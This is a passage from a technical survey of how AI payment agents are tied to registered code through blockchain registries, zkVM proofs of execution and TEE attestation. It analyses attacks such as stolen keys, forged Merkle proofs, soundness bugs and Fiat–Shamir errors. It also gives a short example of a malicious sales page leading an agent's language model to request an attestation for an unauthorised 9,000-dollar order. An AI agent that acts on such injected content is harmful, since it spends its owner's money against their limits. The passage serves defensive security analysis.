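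Separating the two keys is an improvement because an operator can keep the owner key offline between updates, while an agent may use its signing key hundreds of times a day.

### Limiting what one key can change

A registry can also restrict how the owner changes a commitment. The main options differ in how much they hinder an operator who has to fix a dangerous bug quickly.

| Rule | What a thief with one owner key can do | What an urgent fix requires |
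|---|---|---|
| The owner can replace the commitment at once | Install any program immediately | One transaction |
| The commitment can never change | Nothing to this entry | A new entry, which every verifier has to learn about |
| A change takes effect after a delay | Install a program if nobody cancels it in time | The same wait, or an emergency exception |
| Several keys must approve a change | Nothing without the other keys | Reaching enough approvers |
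| New versions join a list and old ones stay | Mislead verifiers who accept the newest version | Each verifier who chose a fixed version must approve the new one |

*zk-X509* (2026) describes a registry that lets people link a blockchain wallet to a conventional digital certificate with a proof. The contract's administrator can set the verification key of the proven program only once, so that commitment can't change afterward. But the administrator can still add to the list of certificate authorities that the registry trusts. A thief with the administrator's key could add their own authority and have it certify anyone, without changing the program.

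Permanence is a drawback when the program has a flaw. Developers who used the faulty RISC Zero library had to rebuild their programs to fix them. A permanent entry would keep listing the old hash, so verifiers would accept the vulnerable program until they learned of the new entry.

A delay gives the owner time to catch a malicious change, but only if somebody is watching the registry and has a separate key that can cancel the change. If one key controls everything, a thief who has it could also cancel the owner's repairs. L2BEAT describes a Polygon contract in which five of nine key holders must approve an upgrade, which then takes effect after three days. The delay doesn't apply in an emergency, so the protection depends on the rules for declaring one.

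Requiring several approvers makes it harder for a thief to change the record, but it can also delay legitimate changes. Suppose each of three keys has a 1% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others. If any two can approve a change, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. If each holder is also unreachable 10% of the time, the operator will fail to find two of them about 3% of the time. Requiring all three makes theft rarer still, but an urgent fix would then get stuck 27% of the time. L2BEAT lists one system that accepts this risk by requiring three separate bodies to agree before an emergency upgrade can go ahead without delay. The theft estimate is too optimistic if the keys sit on laptops in the same office, where one attack could reach all of them.

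A list of versions protects a merchant who has audited version 4 and accepts no other. The thief can add version 5, but the merchant will reject its orders. BAID's timestamps and version records make such a policy possible, but `updateAgent` does not make verifiers follow it. Under this policy, however, a flawed version 4 stays acceptable until the operator withdraws it or the merchant approves another.

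For an agent that spends money, the best compromise is probably to let the owner key withdraw a commitment immediately but delay any replacement for a few days, during which a separate key can cancel it. The operator could stop a dangerous program within minutes, but would then be without the agent until the delay ended. A thief with only the owner key could also switch the agent off, but could not quickly replace it with a malicious one.

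### The keys to the registry itself

These restrictions are part of the registry's code, so anyone who can change the code can change them. A contract on Ethereum normally stays as its developer deployed it, but many developers use a proxy to allow later changes. The proxy is a contract at a fixed address that holds the data and passes each call to a second contract containing the program logic. To upgrade the program, the owner points the proxy at a different contract. Users keep calling the same address, so they may not notice the change.

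According to *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation*, which describes the standard's contracts, all three registries can be upgraded, and only the contract's owner can authorize an upgrade. The new code has full access to the old data. It could remove a waiting period, return a false commitment to one caller, or let a stranger overwrite any agent's entry. Dividing an agent's owner key among five people adds little protection if one person can replace the registry's code.

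The document advises operators to use several approvers or a delay in production and to consider handing ownership to a governance body, but its deployment instructions include a script that reads the owner's private key from a settings file. OpenZeppelin (2020), whose software the registries build on, warned that an upgrade can completely change a contract, and that no project should go into production with a single ordinary account in control of users' funds. The same caution applies to a registry that decides which programs may spend users' funds. Lin and colleagues don't discuss whether anyone can upgrade BAID's Entrypoint, through which users manage their entries.

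A verifier can at least detect an upgrade. The kind of proxy these registries use stores the address of its current code. A merchant who trusts only the audited version can read that address along with the agent's entry, and stop accepting orders if the address changes.

### Reading the record from outside the chain

A contract on the same chain can call the registry and get the current entry directly. The merchant's ordinary software, or a program inside a zkVM, needs someone to supply the entry, and the supplier may be the party being checked. Merkle proofs let the software or program verify the entry without trusting the supplier.

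Every Ethereum block header contains a state root, which is the root of a Merkle tree of all accounts. Each contract's account record contains a storage root, which is the root of a tree of the contract's own data. To prove that the registry contains a commitment, the supplier provides the hashes that lead from the commitment up to the storage root, and from the registry's account record up to the state root. The verifier recomputes both paths and checks that the result is the state root of a real block.

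BAID obtains these hashes with `eth_getProof`, a standard query to an Ethereum node. A program in the zkVM then checks that the hash of the agent's local configuration matches the registered one and that the hashes link the entry to the storage root. The storage root is a public input to the proof, so the verifier can see it, but the proof does not show where it came from.

A dishonest host can therefore invent a small table containing a false entry, build a tree over it and use the root of that tree. Every hash in the proof would be correct. The verifier has to compare the storage root with the chain's and must also get the state root from the chain, for example by running a node or using a light client, a smaller program that checks the signatures on block headers. The verifier should also check the registry's address, because the host could deploy its own copy of the registry contract,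 write a false entry into it and present a storage root that really is on Ethereum. The path from the account record to the state root shows which address the storage belongs to.

A proof from a genuine block can still be out of date. Suppose the owner discovers a theft and withdraws the malicious commitment in block 1,000. The thief can take a Merkle proof from block 999, in which the commitment was still valid, and use it the next day, because its hashes lead to a real state root. If the merchant accepts only blocks up to an hour old, the thief can place orders for up to an hour after the withdrawal.

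A shorter limit reduces that window, but a very short one would reject honest agents whose block expired while they were producing a proof of execution. Requiring the newest block is also risky, because the network can, rarely, replace a block before it becomes final, which takes roughly 15 minutes on Ethereum. A merchant selling a laptop could reasonably use the latest block and check again before shipping. A dispute over an old order depends instead on the entry that was in force when the merchant accepted the order.

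BAID's proof covers the storage slot that holds the AgentID, but the agent's status is a separate variable. `removeAgent` changes the status and preserves the old records. A verifier who checks only the AgentID could therefore accept an agent that its owner has already deregistered, even if the proof is recent. The system also checks whether the agent's permission credential is still valid, but that is recorded separately.

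Revocation on one chain also has no effect on another. An *ERC-8004* agent may have entries on both Ethereum and Base, and Xiong and colleagues note that the links between them are the agent's own unverified statements. An owner who withdraws a commitment on Ethereum must also withdraw it on Base. *zk-X509* addresses a related problem by tying each proof to one chain and registry, so that nobody can use it with another. The merchant should likewise fix the chain and the registry address in advance, and read the commitment and the status from that registry just before accepting an order.

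## Proving execution with a zero-knowledge virtual machine

After reading the current commitment from the registry, the merchant still has to check whether the registered program produced the order. A zkVM can provide evidence of this without requiring the merchant to trust the machine that ran the agent. The prover, who runs the agent inside the zkVM, sends the order with a proof of execution.

Lin and colleagues define what the proof establishes as a relation:

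$$\mathcal{R}_{exec} = \{(P, x_{pub}, x_{prv}, y) : P(x_{pub}, x_{prv}) = y \;\wedge\; \mathrm{CommitProg}(P) = C_P\}.$$

Here $x_{pub}$ stands for the inputs the merchant can see, $x_{prv}$ for the hidden inputs, and $y$ for the output. For the laptop agent, $x_{pub}$ might contain the merchant's order number, $x_{prv}$ the conversation with the buyer, and $y$ the order. The proof convinces the merchant that the registered program produces this order for some private inputs. It does not show where those inputs came from, so a host that feeds the agent a false price still gets a valid proof.

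### From program to proof

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, describe how a zkVM turns a run of a program into a proof. Together with the algorithms that Lin and colleagues list, the process has six steps:

1. **Setup.** The proof system's developers fix its parameters, such as the longest run it supports, and publish a verification key $vk$.
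2. **Commitment.** The operator computes $C_P$ and registers it.
3. **Execution.** The prover runs the program. The zkVM records the register values, memory contents and control signals in a table called the execution trace, with one row per instruction.
4. **Constraints.** A fixed set of polynomial equations defines what a correct table looks like.
5. **Proof.** The prover computes a short proof $\pi$ that the table satisfies all the equations.
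6. **Verification.** The merchant computes $\mathrm{Verify}(vk, C_P, x_{pub}, y, \pi)$ without rerunning the program or seeing the table.

Consider the row in which the laptop agent compares a price of 2,600 dollars with its limit of 2,000. It contains a bit $b$, which should be 1 if the price is over the limit. In simplified form, the constraints for this row are

$$d = 2000 - 2600 + 2^{32}\,b, \qquad b(b-1) = 0, \qquad 0 \le d < 2^{32}.$$

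With $b = 1$, $d$ is 4,294,966,696, which is in range. With $b = 0$, $d$ would be $-600$, which is out of range, so a prover who writes 0 into the table to get the payment through has no valid value for $d$.

Checking every equation in every row would take the merchant longer than rerunning the program. Instead, the prover treats the columns of the table as polynomials and commits to them with a hash. If any row breaks a constraint, two polynomials that should be equal are different. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points, so a check at one random point from a set of size $|F|$ misses the difference with probability at most $d/|F|$. For a degree of about $2^{20}$ and a set of about $2^{124}$ points, this bound is about $2^{-104}$. Other parts of the proof are usually weaker, so the whole system is usually less secure than this.

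The random point must be chosen after the prover commits to the table, because a prover who knew the point in advance could prepare a false table that passes the check there. The merchant is not online to choose the point, so the prover computes it by hashing everything in the proof so far. Replacing a verifier's random choices with a hash in this way is called the Fiat–Shamir transformation.

### Why other code fails the check

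A proof system is sound if nobody with realistic computing power can produce an accepted proof of a false statement, except with negligible probability. Suppose a thief has the agent's signing key and a program $P'$ with no spending cap. Soundness blocks each way of passing off the output of $P'$ as the registered program's:

- The thief can run $P'$ and prove it honestly. The proof is valid for $C_{P'}$, but the merchant verifies it against $C_P$ and gets 0.
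- The thief can run $P'$ and claim the commitment $C_P$. The trace has to start from memory contents that hash to $C_P$, so the thief would need a second program with the same hash.
- The thief can run $P$ and alter the trace, for example by changing $b$ from 1 to 0. The table then breaks a constraint.

Lin and colleagues write that any change to the code makes "proof construction" fail, but this is true only if the prover claims $C_P$. The thief can easily construct a proof for $P'$, which fails only when the merchant checks it against the registered commitment. If the merchant's software instead used the commitment sent with the order, it would accept the proof.

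### Linking the turns of a conversation

An agent usually works over several turns, and proving each turn separately does not link them. When the laptop agent pays, the proof for that turn shows that the program started from some state and produced the order, but not that the state came from the previous turn. The host could therefore invent a state with a larger budget, skip a turn or repeat one.

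BAID closes this gap with recursion, which means verifying one proof while producing the next. Let $S_t$ be the agent's state after turn $t$, and $h_t = H(S_t)$ its hash. At turn $t$, the program does the following inside the zkVM:

1. It verifies the previous proof, $\pi_{t-1}$, and stops if the proof is invalid.
2. It checks that the state it is starting from hashes to $h_{t-1}$, the output of that proof.
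3. It processes the model's reply, runs the chosen tool and computes the new state.
4. It outputs $h_t$, and the zkVM produces $\pi_t$.

A valid $\pi_t$ therefore implies that $\pi_{t-1}$ was valid, which implies the same for $\pi_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start. The merchant only has to verify the last proof to know that the turns happened in this order with none missing.

Two other proofs come before the first turn. One checks the agent's configuration against the registry. The other concerns the operator's face, and proves that two private vectors of 128 numbers, one from the camera and one from the stored template, have a cosine similarity above a threshold $\tau$. The proof does not cover the camera, so a host that has a copy of the template can enter it as both vectors and get a similarity of 1. Unless the program also ties the stored template to the registered configuration, the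 host does not even need the copy, because any vector entered twice satisfies the formula as Lin and colleagues write it.

### A program cannot contain its own hash

The program needs $C_P$ to verify the previous turn's proof, because the same program ran that turn. Writing $C_P$ into the code as a constant is impractical, because changing the constant changes the program's hash. The developer would have to find a value $c$ for which the program containing $c$ hashes to $c$, which is as infeasible as a second-preimage attack.

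BAID therefore supplies $C_P$ as a public input. This lets the prover choose the value, and a thief could try to exploit that:

1. The thief runs $P'$ for the first turn, creates a state with a budget of 50,000 dollars, and generates a valid proof for $C_{P'}$.
2. The thief runs the genuine program $P$ for the second turn, but enters $C_{P'}$ as the commitment for the recursive check. The check passes, because $P'$ did produce the first proof.
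3. The thief sends the merchant the second proof, which is valid for $C_P$.

A merchant who only verifies the last proof against $C_P$ accepts a state that a malicious program created. The merchant must also compare the commitment in the public inputs with the registered one, which exposes $C_{P'}$. The program must require each turn to use the same commitment as the previous turn, so that checking the last value covers them all. In BAID, the verification key $vk$ is also a public input and must be checked in the same way, since a prover who could choose the key could substitute a rigged proof system.

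Lin and colleagues tell outside verifiers to verify the final proof and compare its public outputs with the expected values. A careful verifier would also compare the public inputs $C_P$ and $vk$ with their expected values.

The problem arises only when a program verifies proofs of itself. If the face and configuration checks are separate programs, the developer can finish them first and write their hashes into the main program as constants.

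### Two valid continuations of one state

Recursion prevents replay and reordering, as Lin and colleagues claim, but only within a single chain. The host can still continue the same state twice.

Suppose the laptop agent has a monthly budget as well as its limit per order, and its state after turn 5 shows that 2,000 dollars are left. The host copies this state and runs turn 6 twice, each time buying a 1,900-dollar laptop from a different merchant. Both final proofs are valid, because in each run the program did process turns 1 to 5 and then a permitted turn 6, but the agent has spent 3,800 dollars when it had only 2,000 left. A host can also return to an earlier state if the agent declines a purchase, and try different inputs until it agrees.

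Each merchant can include a fresh order number in the public inputs to stop anyone from reusing an old proof. The merchants also need a shared record of the agent's latest state, because the order number does not help the first merchant find out about the second.

### Suzuki's agent on Solana

Suzuki describes a system that keeps such a record on Solana, a public blockchain. The agent is a small neural network with 416 weights, which combines 5 inputs with a memory of 16 numbers to produce 5 outputs. A standard key-derivation function, HKDF, computes the weights $W$ from the agent's signing key. The weights are pseudorandom and untrained, so the network does nothing useful, and its purpose is to test the binding.

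At registration, a proof shows that the agent's public key and a hash of its weights, $WC$, both come from the same secret key. The chain stores the public key, $WC$ and a hash of the starting state. At each step $t$, the agent produces another proof, which establishes that

$$WC = H(W), \quad H(h_{t-1}) = c_{t-1}, \quad (h_t, y_t) = \mathrm{Step}(h_{t-1}, x_t, W), \quad c_t = H(h_t).$$

In this design, $h_t$ is the network's memory itself and $c_t$ is its hash. The program on Solana accepts the step only if all of these conditions hold:

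- The proof comes from the exact program whose verification key the Solana program contains.
- The agent's key has signed the new state hash and the step number.
- The starting hash $c_{t-1}$ matches the one on the chain.
- The weight hash $WC$ matches the registered one.

It then replaces $c_{t-1}$ with $c_t$. The chain orders the steps, so Suzuki does not need recursion to link them. Solana processes conflicting transactions sequentially, so after one continuation replaces $c_{t-1}$, any other continuation from $c_{t-1}$ fails the third condition.

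Suzuki ran one agent for 2.36 days on Solana's test network. All 166 of its steps, taken about 20 minutes apart, succeeded, although Suzuki had to restart the agent's host program twice. Suzuki also scripted several attacks. The Solana program rejected a step computed with substituted weights, a replay of an old proof, a signature from the wrong key, and a step with no signature check. When two transactions tried to continue the same state, one succeeded and the other failed. Both contained the same new state and differed only in their computation limit. The rule that allows only one to succeed depends only on the starting hash, so it would treat two different new states the same way.

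These tests show that the deployed checks work against the attacks Suzuki thought of, but not how the system would fare against an independent attacker. The weight check mostly protects against the operator, since an outsider without the key already fails the signature check, and a thief with the key can derive the weights and keep control of the identity permanently.

The record also doesn't stop a host from privately computing several continuations and submitting the one it prefers. This is easy in the core version of the protocol, because the prover chooses the input $x_t$.

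On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently removed the upgrade authority from all the current programs, so no one can replace them with versions that check less. Anyone can confirm this on the chain, but anyone who redeploys the design has to remove the authority again.

### Speed and cost

Lin and colleagues timed their prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory, using RISC Zero 1.0. The step timed in each row of the table also verifies the proofs before it.

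| Step | Run the program | Generate the proof | Verify the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison | 9 ms | 15.00 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration check | 13 ms | 31.35 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.14 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.68 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.29 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

The merchant's part takes less than a tenth of a second. The proofs must run one after another and take about 162 seconds in total, so the merchant waits nearly three minutes when an agent pays at turn 3. Proving took between 1,700 and 2,600 times as long as running the program. At that rate, one more second of computation inside the zkVM would add about half an hour or more of proving, although the ratio may be somewhat lower for longer programs because part of the proving time is fixed.

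In the appendix to the same work, Lin and colleagues state that proof size stays constant at 150 to 250 KB however long the conversation, but in their measurements every step adds about 250 KB. They used RISC Zero's "composite" proofs, and the steady growth suggests that each proof contains the earlier ones. If this trend continues, the proof for a 100-turn conversation would be about 25 MB and take about 2.5 seconds to verify. Many zkVMs can compress proofs in an additional step, which might bring the size down to the stated range, but the table doesn't include such a step or the time it would take.

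The timed turns also seem too quick to include the whole BAID protocol. BAID is supposed to verify inside the zkVM that each model reply came from the named server over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. This requires checking the signatures on the server's certificates, deriving the session keys and decrypting the reply. But the turns took only 6 to 9 seconds longer than the configuration check, which mostly computes hashes, and Lin and colleagues mention no TLS session, server or model reply when describing the test. The timings therefore seem to measure only recursion and simple state updates, and a complete turn would probably take longer.

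Suzuki's 2026 figures come from a newer zkVM and faster hardware. SP1 version 5.2.4 took an average of 38.7 seconds per step on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, with a range of 34.7 to 44.7 seconds over 166 proofs. These times include compressing the proof to about 1.5 KB for the blockchain. Three larger variants of the program took 41, 42 and 53 seconds. One card running continuously could prove about 2,200 steps a day.

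Verifying a step on Solana used about 247,000 compute units, the chain's measure of work, which is less than a fifth of what one transaction may use. The basic transaction fee was 10,000 lamports, or 0.00001 SOL (Solana's currency). Neither figure rises for a larger program, but Suzuki expects proving time to grow roughly in line with the amount of arithmetic. Suzuki concedes that for a network this small, with 416 weights, publishing the weights and letting everyone rerun the steps would take fewer resources.

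Neither system proves the computation of a language model, which has billions of weights. At these speeds, a zkVM suits the orchestration code of an agent that makes a few important decisions, such as payments, and can wait a minute or more for each.

### Missing constraints

Soundness depends on the constraints ruling out every incorrect table. A production zkVM has hundreds of thousands of constraints, and its developers can easily leave one out. The merchant wouldn't notice, because a proof that exploits the omission still passes verification.

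Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (*Arguzz*, 2025) found a gap of this kind in RISC Zero. Their tool writes a random calculation in two equivalent ways and combines them in one program that outputs whether the results agree. It then runs the program on a deliberately faulty prover. If the results disagree and the normal verifier still accepts the proof, a constraint is missing. In one test, both halves of the program computed the remainder of 7 divided by 5, and the tool changed one of the divisors to 7. The verifier accepted a proof in which the remainder was 0. RISC Zero's developers rated the flaw critical and paid a $50,000 bounty.

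According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-52484 Detail*, a malicious prover could make the zkVM treat one operand as equal to the other in any instruction that uses three registers. Some comparisons use three registers, and if the compiler had produced one for the laptop agent's payment test, a host could have made the zkVM compare the limit with itself. The 2,600-dollar order would then have passed with $C_P$ unchanged. The flaw affected versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2, so it did not affect BAID's prototype. Two months later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-54873* (2025) recorded another flaw in RISC Zero, whose constraints allowed two answers for some signed divisions and did not properly determine the result of dividing by zero.

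Wen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a flaw in OpenVM, another zkVM. Some instructions contain a 12-bit constant, which OpenVM split into a low part and a high part with the constraint

$$\mathrm{low} + 256 \cdot \mathrm{high} = \mathrm{constant}.$$

The constant $-1$ is stored as 4,095, or $255 + 256 \cdot 15$. The high part has only four bits, so it should never exceed 15, but OpenVM did not enforce this. A prover could use 31 instead, which gives 8,191, and the program would continue with the wrong number.

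Their testing tool systematically searches for such corner cases. It found 14 previously unknown bugs in six leading zkVMs, which the developers have all fixed. On a set of 37 known bugs, it detected 25, whereas Hochrainer and colleagues' tool detected 5. But it detected only one of five known bugs in RISC Zero and two of nine in SP1, the systems that BAID and Suzuki used, so undiscovered bugs very likely remain.

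Eight of the eleven bugs that Hochrainer and colleagues reported only make a zkVM crash or reject a correct run. Such a bug would make the laptop agent lose a sale, but it would not let a fraudulent sale through.

Recursion adds code that can contain bugs, because the constraints must also describe the verifier. OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) reports that SP1 versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 lacked one consistency check in the recursive verifier. A malicious prover could therefore take a proof that the ordinary verifier would reject and wrap it in a recursive proof that passed. Nobody demonstrated a full forgery, and version 6.1.0 fixed the flaw. It did not affect Suzuki's version. In a design like BAID's, where the merchant sees only the last proof, such a flaw could undermine the evidence for every earlier turn.

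### When the prover can predict the challenge

The Fiat–Shamir transformation is another source of errors. Suppose the verifier's final check has the form $a + b\,v = 0$, where $v$ is a value the prover supplies and $a$ and $b$ depend on the random challenges. If $v$ goes into the hash that produces the challenges, changing $v$ also changes $a$ and $b$ unpredictably. If the developers leave $v$ out of the hash, a cheating prover can compute $a$ and $b$ first and then choose $v = -a/b$.

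OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes mistakes of this type in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The security company turned two of them into public puzzles in which players had to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Each fix was one or two lines of code, though Ceno's took about four months to arrive. OtterSec blames research papers that describe proof systems with a live verifier and leave the hashing to implementers. Ordinary tests miss the mistake because they run an honest prover. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* reports another forgery against Jolt, whose verifier accepted an intermediate value from the proof without checking that it followed from the previous step.

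In 2025, the cryptographers Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that careful coding is not always enough to make a proof system secure. They studied systems based on GKR, a protocol that checks a computation layer by layer. According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), for every choice of hash function they can construct a computation designed around that hash for which the verifier accepts a false statement. They also showed how to do this for a computation that behaves exactly like a given honest one.

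This matters more for a dishonest operator than for a thief, because the thief has to work with the program already in the registry, while the operator writes the program and could register one built for the attack. Testing the program's behavior would not reveal this, so an auditor would have to read the code. The published attack applies to GKR-based systems. RISC Zero uses a different type of proof, called a STARK, but STARKs also use a hash in place of random choices, and no one has proved that a similar attack on them is impossible.

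### Trusted setup and frozen verifiers

STARKs need no secret at setup, but they are too large to post on Solana. SP1 therefore produces a STARK and wraps it in a Groth16 proof, which is much smaller but relies on a trusted setup. Participants generate secret random numbers and must destroy them afterwards. Anyone who kept the numbers could forge a proof for any program. SP1 uses one setup for all programs, so Suzuki did not need to organize a new one, but a leak would affect everybody who relies on those proofs.

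Suzuki also lists the software that has to be correct, which includes the compiler, SP1's modified cryptographic libraries, the prover, the verifier on Solana and Solana itself. When someone finds a flaw in this software, users have to stop accepting the old proofs. RISC Zero could block them quickly after the 2025 flaw because its official contract directs each proof to the right verifier. According to NVD, the company disabled version 2.0 in that contract, and applications that used the contract didn't have to do anything. Other applications had to update their own contracts.

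Suzuki's programs are frozen, so if a serious flaw were found in SP1 5.2.4, they would keep accepting forged proofs, and their users would have to move to a new deployment.

### What the prover's machine can see

If these assumptions hold, the merchant can verify that the result is correct without trusting the prover's machine. A malicious host can refuse to run the agent, delay it or choose its inputs, but it cannot get a proof accepted for an output that the registered program would not produce from those inputs.

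The machine that generates the proof processes all the private inputs unencrypted, so whoever controls it can read them. In BAID, these inputs include the owner's face template, the configuration file and the session keys for encrypted connections. In Suzuki's system, they include the signing key, because registration proves a fact about it. An operator who rents a faster machine to shorten the three-minute wait would have to send it the same data.

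A zero-knowledge proof is meant to limit what the verifier learns, but OSV's *GHSA-5xgj-pmjj-gw49* (2024) describes a possible weakness in the privacy of proofs from all RISC Zero versions up to 1.0.2, including the one BAID used. GitLab's copy of the notice adds that the maintainers knew of no attack that exploits the weakness, and that most applications do not depend on this privacy. BAID does depend on it, because its proofs must not reveal the owner's face template.

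## Hardware attestation and keys released only to measured code

A zkVM proof takes tens of seconds to generate, and the machine that generates it has access to every private input. A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids both problems. The agent runs at close to normal speed in memory that the processor encrypts, so the host's operating system cannot read the signing key or the buyer's messages. But the verifier has to trust the processor's manufacturer and, since 2025, has had good reason to ask who has physical access to the server.

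### What the hardware signs

Intel and AMD both sell server processors that can run a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program instead. On any of these, an agent can show what code it is running in five steps:

1. The host loads the agent, and the hardware hashes the code as it loads. The result is the measurement $m$.
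2. The agent generates a key pair inside the TEE. The secret key $sk$ never has to leave.
3. The agent requests a report. It supplies a hash of its public key $pk$ and of a random number $n$ that the verifier has just sent.
4. The hardware signs the report with its attestation key $ak$:

$$\rho = \mathrm{Sign}_{ak}\big(m,\; v,\; H(pk, n)\big),$$

   where $v$ is the version of the processor's firmware.

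5. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate for $ak$, recomputes $H(pk, n)$, and compares $m$ with the measurement in the registry.

If everything matches, the merchant knows that the registered laptop agent, with its 2,000-dollar cap, was running in a TEE and had this public key. From then on, the merchant accepts orders signed with $sk$.

Without the hash of the public key, a dishonest host could start the genuine agent, copy its report and send the merchant a different key. The random number stops the host from reusing an old report. Marlin, whose Oyster platform runs agents in Amazon's TEEs, uses a timestamp for this purpose.

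*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a related weakness in encrypted connections. If the report contains only a random number, nothing links it to a particular connection, so a machine in the middle can present a genuine agent's report as its own. Including the connection's certificate in the report prevents this, as long as the certificate's secret key stays inside the TEE.

Like an image ID, a measurement does not reveal that an intruder has exploited a bug in the running agent.

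### How dstack decides who gets the key

An agent that creates its own key loses it when the machine fails. Several platforms therefore keep the key in a separate service, which releases it only to code with an approved measurement. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes one of these platforms, dstack, in detail. All three authors work at Phala Network, which develops dstack.

On Intel TDX, a dstack machine records its software in five registers as it starts:

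| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The virtual machine's firmware |
| RTMR0 | The virtual hardware, such as processors and memory |
| RTMR1 | The Linux kernel |
| RTMR2 | The file system with the basic tools |
| RTMR3 | The application and the key service it uses |

Each component hashes the next. Software can change the four RTMR registers only by extending them, which replaces the current value $r$ with $H(r \,\|\, d)$ for a new digest $d$. A malicious application therefore can't erase the record of how the machine started.

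The key reaches the agent in four steps:

1. The developers submit the hash of a new version to the application's own smart contract.
2. The contract adds the hash to its list of approved versions once enough designated people have signed.
3. The agent starts in a TEE and sends its report to the key service, which itself runs in TEEs. The service compares the measurement with the list.
4. If they match, the service derives the agent's keys from a root key $k_{root}$ and the application's identifier, and sends them to the agent. One key encrypts the agent's disk, and another signs its messages.

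If an operator deletes the laptop agent's payment test, the program's measurement changes. The key service does not release the key to the modified program, so that program cannot sign as the laptop agent. The merchant no longer needs to examine a report for each agent, because only approved code should be able to get the key. This is the strongest form of the idea for everyday use because ordinary signature-checking software can benefit from it unchanged.

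It also concentrates the risk. Whoever can approve versions in the contract can approve a malicious one, just as a thief with the owner key can replace $C_P$ in BAID. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring several signatures from developers, auditors and community representatives. The root key is even more sensitive, since the keys of every agent on the platform can be derived from it. In the simpler of two designs, every node of the key service holds a full copy of the root key. In the other, each node holds a share, and an attacker needs a set number of shares to reconstruct the key.

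A signing key from this service probably also stays the same when an application is upgraded. Zhou and colleagues define an application's identifier as a hash of its code and configuration, but an approved upgrade can read the old version's data, so the identifier presumably keeps its first value. If a bug in version 3 leaks the signing key, version 4 would receive the same compromised key. Dividing the root key into new shares does not change the signing key. Replacing the root key does, but it also replaces every other application's keys and requires a decision through the governance contract.

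Oasis and Marlin combine attestation and agent keys differently. Oasis says in its introduction to *ERC-8004* that its ROFL framework manages agents' keys in a decentralized way and posts attestations to the Validation Registry, but gives few details. With Marlin, the agent's public key goes onto the blockchain once its attestation passes.

### The report covers the key, not the order

When an order $y$ arrives, the merchant again checks only its signature. The hardware report shows only that a program with measurement $m$ held $sk$ at some earlier moment. Someone else may also have $sk$ now, so $y$ may not have come from that program. If the agent writes the key to a log file by mistake, a thief can copy it and carry out the original code substitution attack. The merchant is now less likely to suspect the attack, because the key came with a genuine hardware report.

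A zkVM's proof of execution covers the order itself, so a copied signing key doesn't help a thief produce one. Marlin's claim that an attestation proves "the code ran honestly" is therefore too strong when the hardware has attested the key only once.

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a wallet contract that either requires an attestation with each agent payment or accepts payments only from a list of approved TEE public keys, and it treats the two options as interchangeable. However, a thief with a leaked key could get a payment past the key list but not past the attestation check. The wallet also requires the user's permission for each payment, which would limit the loss under either option. Acharya assessed the design only by argument and did not test it.

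### Attesting more often

The most direct remedy is to attest every order. The agent puts a hash of the order and the merchant's order number in the report, in place of the hash of its key:

$$\rho_y = \mathrm{Sign}_{ak}\big(m,\; v,\; H(y, n)\big).$$

A thief with only $sk$ cannot make such a report. Sakurai measured the ordinary check of a TDX report at about 14 milliseconds, which a shop would not notice, but did not measure how long the agent takes to obtain the report.

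The protection depends on which code in the TEE can request reports. In dstack, an application can request a report at any time and choose the data it contains. If the laptop agent lets its language model run commands inside the TEE, a malicious sales page might cause the model to request a report for a 9,000-dollar order. The report would be genuine and $m$ would be correct. Only the code that enforces the cap should therefore be able to request reports.

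Another remedy is to replace the key often. The agent generates a new key every hour and gets a new report for it, and the merchant rejects older keys. Each new key needs its own report because if the old key merely signed the new key, a thief with the old key could introduce a key of their own.

Repeating the attestation without changing the key gives much less protection. It shows that the genuine agent is still running and holds $sk$, but this is also true after somebody has copied $sk$. It does let the merchant notice that the owner has withdrawn the program's measurement or that the host has stopped updating its firmware.

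For an agent that places 500 orders a day, the options compare as follows:

| What the merchant requires | Reports | What a thief can do with one copied key |
|---|---|---|
| One report for a permanent key | 1 in total | Sign orders until somebody revokes the key |
| An hourly report for the same key | 24 a day | The same, if the real agent keeps running |
| A new key with a new report every hour | 24 a day | Sign orders for the rest of the hour |
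| A report for every order | 500 a day | Nothing |

Hourly keys give little protection against an unpatched bug, since an attacker can use it again to steal the next key. They suit agents that send many small messages, but a payment probably justifies its own attestation report.

Companies already use short-lived keys for ordinary software. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, a standard that issues short-lived credentials to a program after checking it, as the most mature option for authenticating agents. They add that it authenticates "the container and not the content", meaning that it shows which process is connected but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next.

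### Proofs of execution on small devices

*APEX* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2020) had already presented a way to link an output to one run of a program on microcontrollers, the small processors inside sensors and appliances. These processors usually have no TEE. A simple attestation can show that a sensor's memory holds the right code, but not that the code has run. Malware elsewhere on the sensor could leave the code untouched and write a false temperature where the result belongs.

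APEX adds a small circuit that watches the processor and controls a one-bit flag. A proof works like this:

1. The verifier sends a random challenge.
2. The program runs and writes its output to a fixed region of memory. The flag is 1 only if the program ran from its first instruction to its last without interruption.
3. If anything changes the code or the output after the run, the circuit sets the flag to 0.
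4. A protected routine computes a keyed hash of the challenge, the code, the output and the flag. No other software can read its key.

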